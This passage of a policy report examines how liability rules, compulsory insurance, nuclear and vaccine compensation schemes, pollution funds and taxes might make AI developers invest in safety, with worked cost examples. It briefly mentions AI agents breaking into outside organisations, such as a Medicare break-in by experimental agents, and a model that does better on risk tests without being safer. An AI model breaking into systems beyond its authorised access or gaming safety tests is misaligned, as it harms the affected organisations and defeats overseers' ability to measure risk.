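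A premium can be wrong in some ways and still make developers careful, though. If the insurer in the worked example adds $100 million to every developer's bill because it is nervous, the developer may decide not to release the model, but its safety budget does not change. If the insurer thinks the danger is twice what it is, each extra dollar the developer spends on safety lowers the premium by twice as much as it should, and the developer spends $150 million instead of $115 million. The damaging mistakes are underestimating the danger, which competition for customers encourages, and failing to notice improvements, which is likely because a model's safety is hard to measure.

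Trout argues that even crude premiums, based on how many people use a model and for what, would make developers pay more as they deployed more. This would at least discourage deployment, even if it did not make developers more careful. But premiums would have to be far larger than $200 million a year to change the plans of companies with revenue in the tens of billions.

Conditions on cover look more promising than premiums. An insurer does not need to estimate the odds of harm to refuse cover to a developer that runs experimental agents on the open internet without its usual safeguards. An auditor could check compliance with that rule, and the Medicare break-in would probably not have happened if OpenAI had followed it. But insurers would need to learn which rules work. Kenneally's figures suggest that standard cybersecurity controls would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents, so insurers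 cannot simply reuse their cybersecurity checklists.

Compulsory insurance has its strongest effect when no insurer will sell the cover, because the law then stops the developer from operating, as happened to some of the worst drillers in Texas. The requirement is also least credible then, because a government that wanted its AI industry to grow would be tempted to lower the required sum or take on the risk itself. When private insurers would not fully cover nuclear power stations in the 1950s, the American government took on some of the risk.

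## What does nuclear liability show?

American nuclear operators have had to insure against catastrophe since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, says Congress wanted to ensure that the public would have money to claim after an accident and to encourage private companies to enter an industry that one accident might bankrupt. In 2024, Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

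### Who pays after a reactor accident?

Victims would draw on the sources below in order. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Source of money | Amount per accident | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own insurance | $500 million | Private insurers |
| Retrospective premium | About $15 billion | Owners of all 95 large reactors, $158 million per reactor |
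| Surcharge of 5% | About $750 million | The same owners |
| Compensation beyond $16.3 billion | Whatever Congress approves | The act does not specify |

If an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the site's insurance covers, the owners of every large reactor owe a retrospective premium, which is the same amount for each reactor. The act limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full premium would take almost seven years. No owner has ever had to pay this premium.

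The site's insurance is cheap. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium at about $1.5 million per site in 2025, or 0.3% of the cover. Insurers wanted 6% to 10% of the cover to insure against an AI catastrophe. Yet despite their long experience, Trout notes, nuclear insurers offer little more cover after inflation than they did in 1957.

Suppose a company with one reactor causes $16.3 billion of damage. Its insurer pays $500 million, and the company itself pays $166 million, or 1% of the damage. Other reactors' owners pay nearly all the rest. In the worked example, a developer that expects to pay 1% of a harm spends nothing on safety. Nuclear operators spend heavily on safety, so the damages they would owe to the public cannot be their main reason for doing so.

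The liability limit could matter in a very bad accident. The NRC's estimates for the most expensive accidents range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). At the top of that range, the industry would pay less than a third of the damage.

Small reactors are exempt from most of the scheme. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need a single policy of at most $74 million and would owe no retrospective premium. The federal government would pay further damages, up to a total of $560 million. A shared fund for AI would also need a threshold below which developers are mostly exempt, and developers would have a reason to stay just below it.

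### One company answers for everyone

Channelling makes the operator alone responsible for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused it. In the United States, victims can still sue the supplier, but the operator's insurance pays for anyone who is liable. Brown (2021), writing for a group of energy contractors, calls this the "omnibus" feature. Many other countries bar claims against suppliers. In 2016, a Tokyo court dismissed a suit over the Fukushima accident against General Electric, which had supplied reactors to the plant.

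Investors care about this protection. In July 2026 Japanese lenders were holding up a $40 billion reactor project in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared liability for a meltdown there, according to a Financial Times report in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had promised only verbally that the lenders would owe nothing.

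Operators also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which the act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so the rule comes close to strict liability. Claimants must still prove that the accident caused their injury.

Channelling liability to the operator weakens a supplier's reason to be careful, but the operator can make up for some of this in its contracts. It employs engineers who understand reactors, and it knows who its suppliers are long before any accident. Coase expected bargaining to work under these conditions.

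### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. About 2,000 residents who blamed radiation for their illnesses lost in court because they could not show that they had received a high enough dose. The NRC never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver of defences did not apply.

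Japan's 1961 law made nuclear operators liable without limit and without proof of fault, but required them to hold only ¥120 billion of cover per site, about $1.5 billion in 2011. In March 2011, a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The operator, TEPCO, had net assets of roughly $30 billion before the accident.

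The Japanese government set up a public body to finance TEPCO's payments with government bonds, which TEPCO and the other nuclear companies repay over decades. In 2012 it also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took control. Shareholders lost about nine-tenths of their money, but the company survived. The other companies' payments were in effect a retrospective premium, but Japan introduced them only after the accident, too late to give those companies a reason to monitor TEPCO.

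If the Fukushima accident had happened in the United States, the nuclear industry would have owed up to $47.8 billion, because the limit on retrospective premiums applies separately to each of the three reactors. That is about half of the damage in Japan, but more than TEPCO was worth. When damage exceeds what a company owns, a capped scheme with a shared fund can make the industry pay more than unlimited liability would.

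### Did insurance make reactors safer?

Serious safety incidents at American reactors have fallen by more than 90% since 1979, and Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives insurers a good part of the credit. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the site policies, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates poorly. Its ratings broadly agree with the NRC's reports.

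The insurers also estimated the risk more accurately than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest official study had estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years. A 1992 review of actual incidents supported the insurers' estimate.

After Three Mile Island, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants and relies mostly on peer pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, covers operators for damage to their own sites, requires them to join INPO and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. When one company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the removal of the company's two top executives.

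Reddy, in a blog post on insurance and AI, credits retrospective premiums with giving every operator a stake in the others' safety. The timing counts against this. Congress had introduced these premiums in 1975, at up to $5 million per reactor, but operators set up INPO only after Three Mile Island, an accident that did not trigger the premiums. The accident frightened the industry because it could lead to a loss of public support and stricter regulation.

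That fear did not always favour safety. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Trout cites this as evidence that operators policed one another, but the pressure also kept information from the public.

A nuclear operator's own losses probably give it a stronger incentive to operate safely than its liability premiums do. The Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times what the insurers paid to the public. An operator also loses about $1 million of electricity sales for each day a large reactor is shut down, which is nearly as much as a year's liability premium. An AI developer has less to lose from an accident, because a model that harms other people still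 works afterward.

Licensing makes it even harder to isolate the effect of insurance. Every commercial reactor in the United States has had both a licence and insurance, so researchers cannot compare insured reactors with uninsured ones. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, as INPO and NEIL were starting work. Japan combined unlimited liability with a regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and liability did not make up for weak supervision before the Fukushima accident. But Fukushima was a single accident with an extraordinary natural cause.

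Better evidence may come from current reforms. The NRC has proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026) and, in April, a faster licensing route for microreactors (NRC, 2026). If licensing becomes lighter while insurance for large reactors stays the same, researchers could see whether those reactors' safety records worsen. Microreactors would be a poor test because they would not be subject to the retrospective premium, so pressure from both licensing and liability would be weaker.

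### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy, since operators do not pay to insure the damage above it. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reinterpreted the same insurance data in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at $600,000.

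The size of the subsidy from the liability cap is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are. If an accident did $56.8 billion of damage, $40.5 billion would lie above the cap. The subsidy would then be about $4 million a year per reactor if each reactor's yearly chance of such an accident were 1 in 10,000, and about $40,000 if it were 1 in a million.

At the lower estimates, the subsidy is too small to affect how many reactors companies build. At the higher estimates, it would be large enough to matter, since a large reactor sells roughly $300 million to $400 million of electricity a year. Some of the subsidy would remain even without a liability cap, because a bankrupt operator could not pay all the damages.

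### Five developers share one bill

Suppose five developers each release a model like the one in the worked example and agree to split any $10 billion loss equally. Each pays $2 billion no matter which one causes the accident, so each acts as if s = 0.2. Each spends about $69 million on safety, and its model has a 2.5% chance of causing an accident.

Each developer also expects to pay for the others' accidents. Five models, each with a 2.5% risk of an accident, cost it $250 million on average, and its own safety spending brings the total to $319 million. If all five developers spent $150 million on safety, the risk from each model would fall to 0.5% and each developer's total cost to $200 million. Each would therefore save about $120 million under an agreement to do this.

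But each developer would also be tempted to break the agreement. One that quietly went back to spending $69 million on safety would save $40 million but cost each of the other four $40 million, so the others would have good reason to pay for inspections. With 95 equal firms, each would pay about 1% of any loss and, if left alone, would spend nothing on safety. One firm's lapse would cost each of the others only about $10 million, so each would be more tempted to let the others pay for inspections.

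Friedman's rule would give the responsible company more reason to be careful than an equal split would, because that company's own money would normally be used first. Its rivals would still have a reason to inspect.

### A nuclear-style law for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting the nuclear scheme to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or whether biological weapons or critical infrastructure were involved. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, whether or not it was at fault, and would have to carry insurance.

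Making developers exclusively liable would let insurers commit all their capacity to one policy, instead of covering the developer, the cloud provider and the deployer separately for the same accident. It would also reverse the contract terms that the Future of Life Institute complains about. But it would depart from the nuclear model, which holds a reactor's operator liable and protects its designer, because the operator resembles a deployer and the designer resembles a developer. Trout justifies the change by arguing that deployers can do less to prevent accidents as models become more autonomous and harder for outsiders to understand.

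Trout wants the cap set well above what developers could pay, so that it doesn't reduce what they stand to lose. He doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make them more careful. But Anthropic's valuation has since grown to several times that amount, so a $200 billion cap would protect its shareholders. Under the worked example's formula, a developer facing a $5 trillion disaster with that cap would spend $300 million on safety instead of the ideal $461 million, making the disaster 25 times as likely. The formula may exaggerate this effect because it assumes that developers never run out of useful precautions.

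*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a mutual insurer modelled on NEIL, backed by a rule like Friedman's. It also suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The price of the bonds would show how likely investors thought the disaster was.

### Can the rules for reactors work for models?

AI has the advantage of having few leading developers, as the five-firm example shows. But American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a safer plant, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, as a possible start but still far from an AI equivalent of INPO.

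Reactors also stay in one place, so the NRC can count them to determine the size of the shared fund, and inspectors can visit them. After a nuclear accident, one federal court handles the claims, whereas an AI accident could affect dozens of countries, each with its own courts and rules on damages. Tran also questions whether governments should underwrite private AI risks when the technology's public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines or clean energy.

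Unlike a reactor, an AI model can be copied easily once its developer has published the weights, and neither the developer nor an insurer can then count the copies, inspect them or switch them off. The developer could still owe a retrospective premium for each published model, but the premium could not rise with use, whereas an electricity company's premium rises when it builds another reactor.

Nuclear insurance covers accidents caused by theft and sabotage, so it offers a precedent for making developers pay when criminals misuse their models. But a criminal can get access to a chatbot by subscribing, which is much easier than getting into a guarded nuclear plant, so insurers would have to judge how well a developer screens its users as well as how well it tests its models. A rule that made only the developer liable would also need exceptions, so that criminals and deployers that knowingly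 removed the safeguards would still be liable.

Finally, a reactor cannot run without a licence, and the NRC requires insurance for one, so an operator that lost its cover would have to shut down. Operators heed INPO's warnings partly because the NRC can act on them. American AI developers need no licence to train or release a model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their testing for outsiders to check their safety claims. An AI mutual could demand that information and cancel the cover of a developer that refused, but the developer could still release its models unless the law required insurance.

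## Do compensation funds weaken the incentive to be safe?

Whether a no-fault compensation fund weakens the incentive to be safe depends mostly on where its money comes from. If every company pays the same levy whatever its safety record, an accident costs the responsible company nothing extra. If the fund pays the victims and then bills the responsible company, that company still has a reason to be careful. American programmes for vaccines, toxic waste and oil spills include examples of both.

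### The vaccine bargain

In the late 1970s and 1980s, parents and television programmes blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) for brain damage in children. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), its manufacturers faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that it could owe 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine.

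Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes how it works. Someone who thinks a vaccine injured them files a petition against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. The health department's medical staff review the records, government lawyers respond, and one of eight "special masters", who act much like judges, decides the case.

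The decision often depends on the injury table, which lists the injuries linked to each of 16 kinds of vaccine and the period in which symptoms must appear. The table links chronic arthritis to rubella vaccines, for example. If a petitioner's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the petitioner has to prove causation. No petitioner has to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

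Manufacturers pay an excise tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so the tax is 75 cents on a flu shot and $2.25 on a dose against measles, mumps and rubella. The tax raised $131 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026). The trust fund held $4.66 billion at the end of that year and earned more from interest than from the tax.

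By August 2026 the programme had compensated 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360. It had paid petitioners about $5 billion and lawyers another $650 million, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, which helps run the programme. For vaccines distributed between 2006 and 2024, it made about two awards per million doses. About 60% of the compensation comes from settlements in which the department did not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury, so the awards are a poor measure of how many people vaccines have hurt.

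A petitioner can still sue the manufacturer after rejecting the decision, or after withdrawing because 240 days passed without one. But the Act restricts those lawsuits. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures at six months old, after a dose of DTP. Her petition failed, and her parents sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, for not selling a safer design. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the Act barred all design-defect claims. Victims can still sue over a badly made batch or an inadequate warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) reports that hundreds of people sued Merck over its Gardasil vaccine in 2022.

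Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, thought Congress had left vaccine design to regulators. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling left nobody to make manufacturers keep up with scientific advances.

### What did the lawsuits change?

Lederle charged about $11 for a dose of DTP vaccine in 1986 and set aside $8 of that for liability. *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Richard Manning, 1994) attributed most of the rise in the vaccine's price to litigation.

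As the taxi fare example showed, a higher price under strict liability isn't necessarily a failure. But lawsuits can also make a manufacturer pay for harm its product did not cause. Samuel Berkovic and colleagues (2006) tested 14 patients whose brain disease doctors or families had blamed on the whooping cough vaccine, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. A safer vaccine would probably not have prevented most of those illnesses, so the fear of paying damages for them gave a company little reason to develop one.

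Amy Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied how three vaccine policies affected research: the 1986 Act's protection from lawsuits, a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and Medicare's decision to cover flu shots. The policies were associated with about 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines for the diseases they covered. She found no similar increase in earlier-stage research, which suggests that companies mostly moved existing ideas into trials.

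This supports part of the case for the Act, since companies seem to have invested more when they expected vaccines to be more profitable. It does not isolate the effect of liability, because two of the three policies raised demand for vaccines instead. The new vaccines that companies tested were also not necessarily safer.

### Why a flat levy gives no reason to be safer

Suppose a fund pays all the victims of the $10 billion accident in the worked example, bars them from suing and charges every developer the same levy. As with a flat insurance premium, the developer spends nothing on safety. If the fund instead recovers half of the loss from the responsible developer, that developer spends about $115 million on it.

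| Rule | Share of the harm the developer pays (s) | Safety spending | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only, and one victim in five recovers half the loss | 0.1 | $35 million | 5% |
| Flat levy, no lawsuits | 0 | $0 | 10% |
| Fund recovers half the loss, no lawsuits | 0.5 | $115 million | 1% |

Replacing weak lawsuits with a flat levy therefore makes an accident twice as likely, while replacing them with a fund that recovers half the loss from the developer makes it one-fifth as likely. The flat levy would have to raise $1 billion per release to cover the average payments from a 10% chance of a $10 billion accident. A fund that recovered half the loss would need only $50 million. With safety spending and expected repayments added, each developer's total cost under that fund would be about $215 million.

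A levy of $1 billion per release would stop many releases, but it would stop careful and careless developers alike. The vaccine tax has the same defect on a smaller scale. Congress first based each vaccine's rate on how much it expected that vaccine to cost the fund, charging $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 29 cents for polio vaccine. But two manufacturers of the same kind of vaccine paid the same rate, so neither could lower its tax by making a safer version. Since 1997 the rate has not varied with risk.

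American vaccines nevertheless became safer in some respects after 1986. In the 1990s, doctors switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects. In 2000, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced the oral polio vaccine, which had been paralysing about eight Americans a year, with an injected one that cannot cause polio.

Regulators did much of the work of keeping vaccines safe. A manufacturer cannot sell a vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed its trials and factory. The 1986 Act also required the government to set up the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). Reports to that system helped expose a bowel blockage in infants who had received the first rotavirus vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999, about a year after launch,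 and the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each tested theirs on more than 60,000 infants.

Offit (2026), in *RFK Jr.’s Next Move*, lists the rotavirus vaccine's side effect among several rare harms that researchers detected, including a paralysing illness after a 1976 swine flu vaccine and heart inflammation after some Covid vaccines. Offit is not a neutral judge, since he co-invented a later rotavirus vaccine. But the rotavirus case shows that a manufacturer has reason to care about safety even without fearing a lawsuit, because it can lose its whole market when officials withdraw a recommendation. AI developers, which need no licence, face much less pressure of this kind.

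### The programme in 2026

A system that relies on officials is vulnerable to whoever is in charge. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, has called the compensation programme "broken", according to Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries* (2026). In January 2026 his department dismissed half of the commission that reviews changes to the injury table, according to The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026).

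In March, Aaron Siri, a lawyer and Kennedy ally, petitioned the department to add more than 300 conditions to the table and threatened to sue if it refused. Axios' *HHS pressed to expand vaccine injury table* (2026) calls this a test of the administration. Kennedy has also argued for covering autism. The programme examined thousands of autism claims in the 2000s and found no credible evidence that vaccines were responsible.

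The table matters so much because petitioners with a listed injury do not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Petitions rose after the department added shoulder injuries in 2017. Over the past decade the programme has compensated 77% of the petitions it decided, up from 28% in the decade before. If the department added a common condition that vaccines do not cause, 5,000 awards of $1 million each would exhaust the trust fund, and Congress would have to raise the tax or let the fund fail. Experts told ProPublica that drastic changes could drive manufacturers out of the market.

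A proposed change to the childhood vaccination schedule could also affect the programme, because a vaccine can join it only after the CDC recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women. A court suspended a new schedule on 16 March, and the government appealed on 29 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. In August the department asked for public comments on its recommendation categories, including their legal consequences.

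On 8 October Kennedy announced a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination, payments to doctors who report suspected injuries, searches of electronic medical records and changes to the reporting system. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes him as a vaccine sceptic, but some of these measures could improve surveillance under almost any health secretary. Paying doctors would produce more reports, but many illnesses follow vaccination by coincidence, so researchers would still have to work out which ones vaccines had caused.

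People injured by Covid vaccines have to use a different and much weaker programme. Congress created the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program in 2005 so that companies would not hesitate to make products for emergencies. Its staff decide claims without a judge, claimants cannot appeal to a court, and the programme does not pay for lawyers. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 (under 2%) eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). About three quarters of its payments have been under $10,000.

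Manufacturers pay no levy into this programme and usually cannot be sued, so they generally do not pay for injuries. According to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*, the health department planned to propose an injury table for Covid vaccines in November 2026. The table could make claims easier to prove, but it would not change who pays them.

### Funds that bill the polluter

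Congress took the opposite approach to toxic waste. The 1980 Superfund law taxed oil and chemicals to create a fund for cleaning up abandoned sites, but it also let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recover the cost from companies that had contributed to the pollution. Their liability is strict and usually joint, so the EPA can charge one company for a whole site unless the company shows that it caused a separate part of the damage. The liability is also retroactive, so it covers waste that companies dumped legally decades before the law passed.

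The EPA credits responsible parties with paying for roughly 70% of Superfund cleanups. The program's taxes, which paid for sites that had nobody left to charge, expired at the end of 1995, and over the next decade the fund's balance fell from almost $5 billion to less than $200 million. Congress then paid for most of the government's share out of general revenue until it revived the taxes in 2022 and 2023. Cleanups that depended on public money suffered, but a company that polluted during those years still had to pay to clean up its own site, so liability still gave it a reason to be careful.

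*Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) found that cleanups reduced birth defects by roughly 20% to 25% among babies whose mothers lived nearby. The best evidence that liability also prevented new pollution is still Akey and Appel's study of parent companies and their subsidiaries.

Superfund's harsher features did less for safety. Retroactive liability cannot change what a company has already done. Joint liability encourages companies to fight over shares, since each can save money by proving that another owes more. Jan Paul Acton and Lloyd Dixon's *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992) estimated that insurers spent 88% of their Superfund money on lawyers and other dispute costs, and the rest on cleanup. For the very large industrial companies in the study, the share spent on disputes was about 21%.

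The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a cleaner model for AI. Congress authorized its use in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Oil companies pay into the fund through a tax, now 9 cents a barrel. When oil spills, the Coast Guard can draw on the fund without waiting for a court to decide who is responsible, and then bill the spiller. The fund also covers spills whose source nobody can find and damage that the spiller cannot or will not pay for.

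A spiller is strictly liable up to a limit, which depends on the size of the vessel or the type of facility. The limit does not apply if the spiller was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. Operators of larger ships must also show that they could pay up to their limit, which makes the fund less likely to be left with costs it can't recover. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the government drew on the fund for the response and recovered hundreds of millions of dollars from BP and its partners.

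Tankers spilled far less oil in American waters after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 increased liability for spills. The act also required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out single-hulled ones by 2015, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from liability.

| Programme | Who pays in | What an injury costs the responsible company |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine injury programme | Manufacturers, at a flat rate per disease prevented | Usually nothing extra |
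| Emergency products, including Covid vaccines | Taxpayers | Usually nothing |
| Superfund | Oil and chemical companies, and taxpayers | Up to the whole cleanup |
| Oil spill fund | Oil companies, per barrel | The cleanup and damages, often up to a limit |

### What could a fund do for AI?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider letting the manufacturers, owners and users of robots limit their liability by paying into a compensation fund, much like the American vaccine compensation program. The Commission never proposed it. Olivia and Gábor Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, suggest "guarantee schemes", at least partly funded by industry, for claims that victims would almost never win in court. They take the idea from financial regulation, where similar schemes protect bank depositors.

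Lawyers have worked out more detailed plans for self-driving cars. Tracy Pearl (2018), in *Compensation at the Crossroads*, proposes a fund to pay crash victims and would expect participating manufacturers to share safety data and improve their designs. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, would replace most lawsuits over injuries from highly automated cars with a no-fault scheme that manufacturers finance. Each manufacturer would be responsible for the injuries its own cars caused, so it would still have an incentive to build safer cars even where victims could no longer sue.

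A fund would probably help most with losses like those from the 2026 break-ins, which can be traced to a developer but are individually too small to sue over. Suppose a developer's agents break into 1,000 organisations, and each spends $20,000 checking its systems. A fund could pay standard claims for staff time and send the developer a single bill for $20 million. The developer would then pay for all of the harm instead of none of it.

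Charging developers for incidents would give them another reason to hide break-ins, so the fund could charge more for incidents that a developer failed to report. It could also reduce payments to organisations that had ignored a known flaw.

Fraud by an unidentified criminal using an unidentified model is like an oil spill from an unknown source. The fund could compensate the victims out of the levy, but it would have nobody to bill, so the payments wouldn't make any developer more careful. The fund would also have to decide which frauds involved AI. Someone who paid a caller imitating their daughter may have no recording, and a human mimic could have made the same call. If the fund took victims at their word, it would pay for a lot of ordinary fraud, but if it required technical proof, it might reject nearly everyone, as the emergency vaccine compensation programme does.

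An injury table could settle some of these cases by presuming causation, but whoever wrote the table would control most of the spending, as the fight over the vaccine table shows. Misinformation is even less suited to a compensation fund, for the same reasons that keep it out of court. Paying everyone whose job had disappeared would amount to a welfare programme with its own tax.

When an AI system harms someone in another country, it can be hard to determine which country's courts and law apply. Tran describes an Australian mayor who faced this problem when he considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. An international fund could pay such a person without settling that question, but governments would first have to agree on who contributes and what counts as an injury. Tran expects rivalry over AI to make that agreement difficult.

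A fund would also have trouble covering a catastrophe. The vaccine trust fund took decades to build, and its entire balance would cover less than half of the $10 billion accident in the worked example. Governments could let an AI fund borrow and repay the debt from later levies, but if the accident had destroyed the responsible company, the surviving companies would pay those levies.

A compensation fund could be financed by a levy on developers' revenue. This is easy to collect, but a developer that gives away its model's weights may have little revenue. Other developers would then pay for harm done with its model, much as oil companies pay for spills whose source is unknown. A levy on the computing power used in training would cover more of these releases, but developers would owe the same amount whether or not they had tested their models carefully.

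Developers would probably ask for protection from lawsuits in return for paying into a fund. Vaccine manufacturers had a good argument for this protection, because lawsuits threatened the supply of a product that protects even people who don't use it. The argument is weak for the leading AI developers, which are growing quickly, though it might be stronger for a small company that earns little profit on a medical tool.

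Lawsuits also uncover information. A petition for compensation for a vaccine injury is filed against the government, so the manufacturer does not normally have to hand over internal documents. If an AI fund barred lawsuits in the same way, the public could lose one of its few ways of learning what a developer knew before an accident. To make up for this, the fund would need the power to demand test results and logs.

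Letting victims keep every right to sue has drawbacks too. A victim could take a quick payment and then sue for the same loss, and developers would pay for both the fund and the lawyers. The oil spill fund avoids most of this because anyone it compensates hands over their claim, and the government pursues the spiller. An AI fund could do the same and still let victims reject its offer and sue.

Whether the fund made developers more careful would then depend on how much of the loss it recovered from them. In the worked example, a fund that recovered 5% or less would make developers no more careful than a flat levy does. A fund with plenty of levy money and a government anxious not to offend its AI industry might well fail to pursue recoveries, so the law should set the developer's share in advance and require the fund to collect it.

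## Would a tax on AI work better than liability?

A tax could make developers pay for harm even if no victim ever sued. It could also collect the money before an accident, from a company that could not pay the damages afterwards. But a Pigouvian tax, one equal to the harm an activity does to others, makes a developer more careful only if being careful lowers the bill. The American vaccine tax does not reward care in this way, since two makers of the same vaccine pay the same rate. Most taxes that a government could easily impose on AI would have the same defect.

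### What could a government tax?

In a July 2026 paper surveying possible taxes on AI, Faivre and Cen set two conditions for a tax meant to reduce harm. The tax base, which is what the government measures and charges for, should follow the harmful activity as closely as possible and be something the taxpayer can still reduce.

| Tax base | What it follows | How a developer could lower its bill |
|---|---|---|
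| Tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | How much people use the model | Shorter answers or fewer customers |
| Computing power used in training | Roughly, how capable the model is | Smaller or more efficient training runs |
| Revenue | How well the product sells | Lower prices, or giving the model away |
| Electricity and water | Strain on local supplies | More efficient data centres, or a move elsewhere |
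| A measured risk score | The chance of an accident, if the tests are good | A safer model, or one that only does better on the tests |

Electricity comes closest to meeting both conditions, because meters already record its use and the strain on a local grid grows with that use. Faivre and Cen explain that a tax on the electricity a data centre uses would encourage it to use less, while a tax on the capacity it reserves would encourage it to make its demand more predictable. The rate should also vary by place, since using a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one. But an electricity tax would do nothing to prevent break-ins by AI agents, because an agent with good safeguards may use as much power as one without them.

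A token tax would not cover the training of new models, and could push large customers to run models on their own computers. A tax on buying time in data centres would cover training too, but the biggest developers could avoid it by building their own data centres. Lawmakers would also have to define who counts as an AI company for any of these taxes. One option in the survey is to tax companies that advertise their products as AI, which would discourage them from exaggerating how much AI their products use.

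Faivre and Cen think some harms, such as discrimination and lost privacy, should not be taxed, because a tax would imply that a company may cause a certain amount of harm as long as it pays.

### What each tax does to the safety budget

Suppose the victims of the $10 billion accident in the worked example could not sue. The developer would spend nothing on safety and have a 10% chance of causing the accident, so the expected harm would be $1 billion. If its model processes 1,000 trillion tokens, a tax equal to the expected harm would be $1 per million tokens.

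Now suppose the higher price cuts use by a fifth, and the chance of an accident falls in proportion, to 8%. The tax has prevented $200 million of expected harm. But the developer still spends nothing on safety, because its bill is $800 million whether its model is safe or not. In symbols, it minimises

x + t · q

where x is safety spending, t is the tax per token and q is the number of tokens. The tax term does not contain x, so spending more on safety saves no tax.

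A charge on measured risk does contain x. If tests detect a share m of the danger, the developer minimises

x + m · p(x) · H

This is the original formula with m in place of s, so the developer spends 50 · ln(20m).

| Charge | Safety spending | Chance of accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1 billion |
| Token tax that cuts use by a fifth | $0 | 8% | $800 million |
| Risk charge, tests detect a tenth of the danger | $35 million | 5% | $500 million |
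| Risk charge, tests detect half | $115 million | 1% | $100 million |
| Risk charge, tests detect all of it | $150 million | 0.5% | $50 million |

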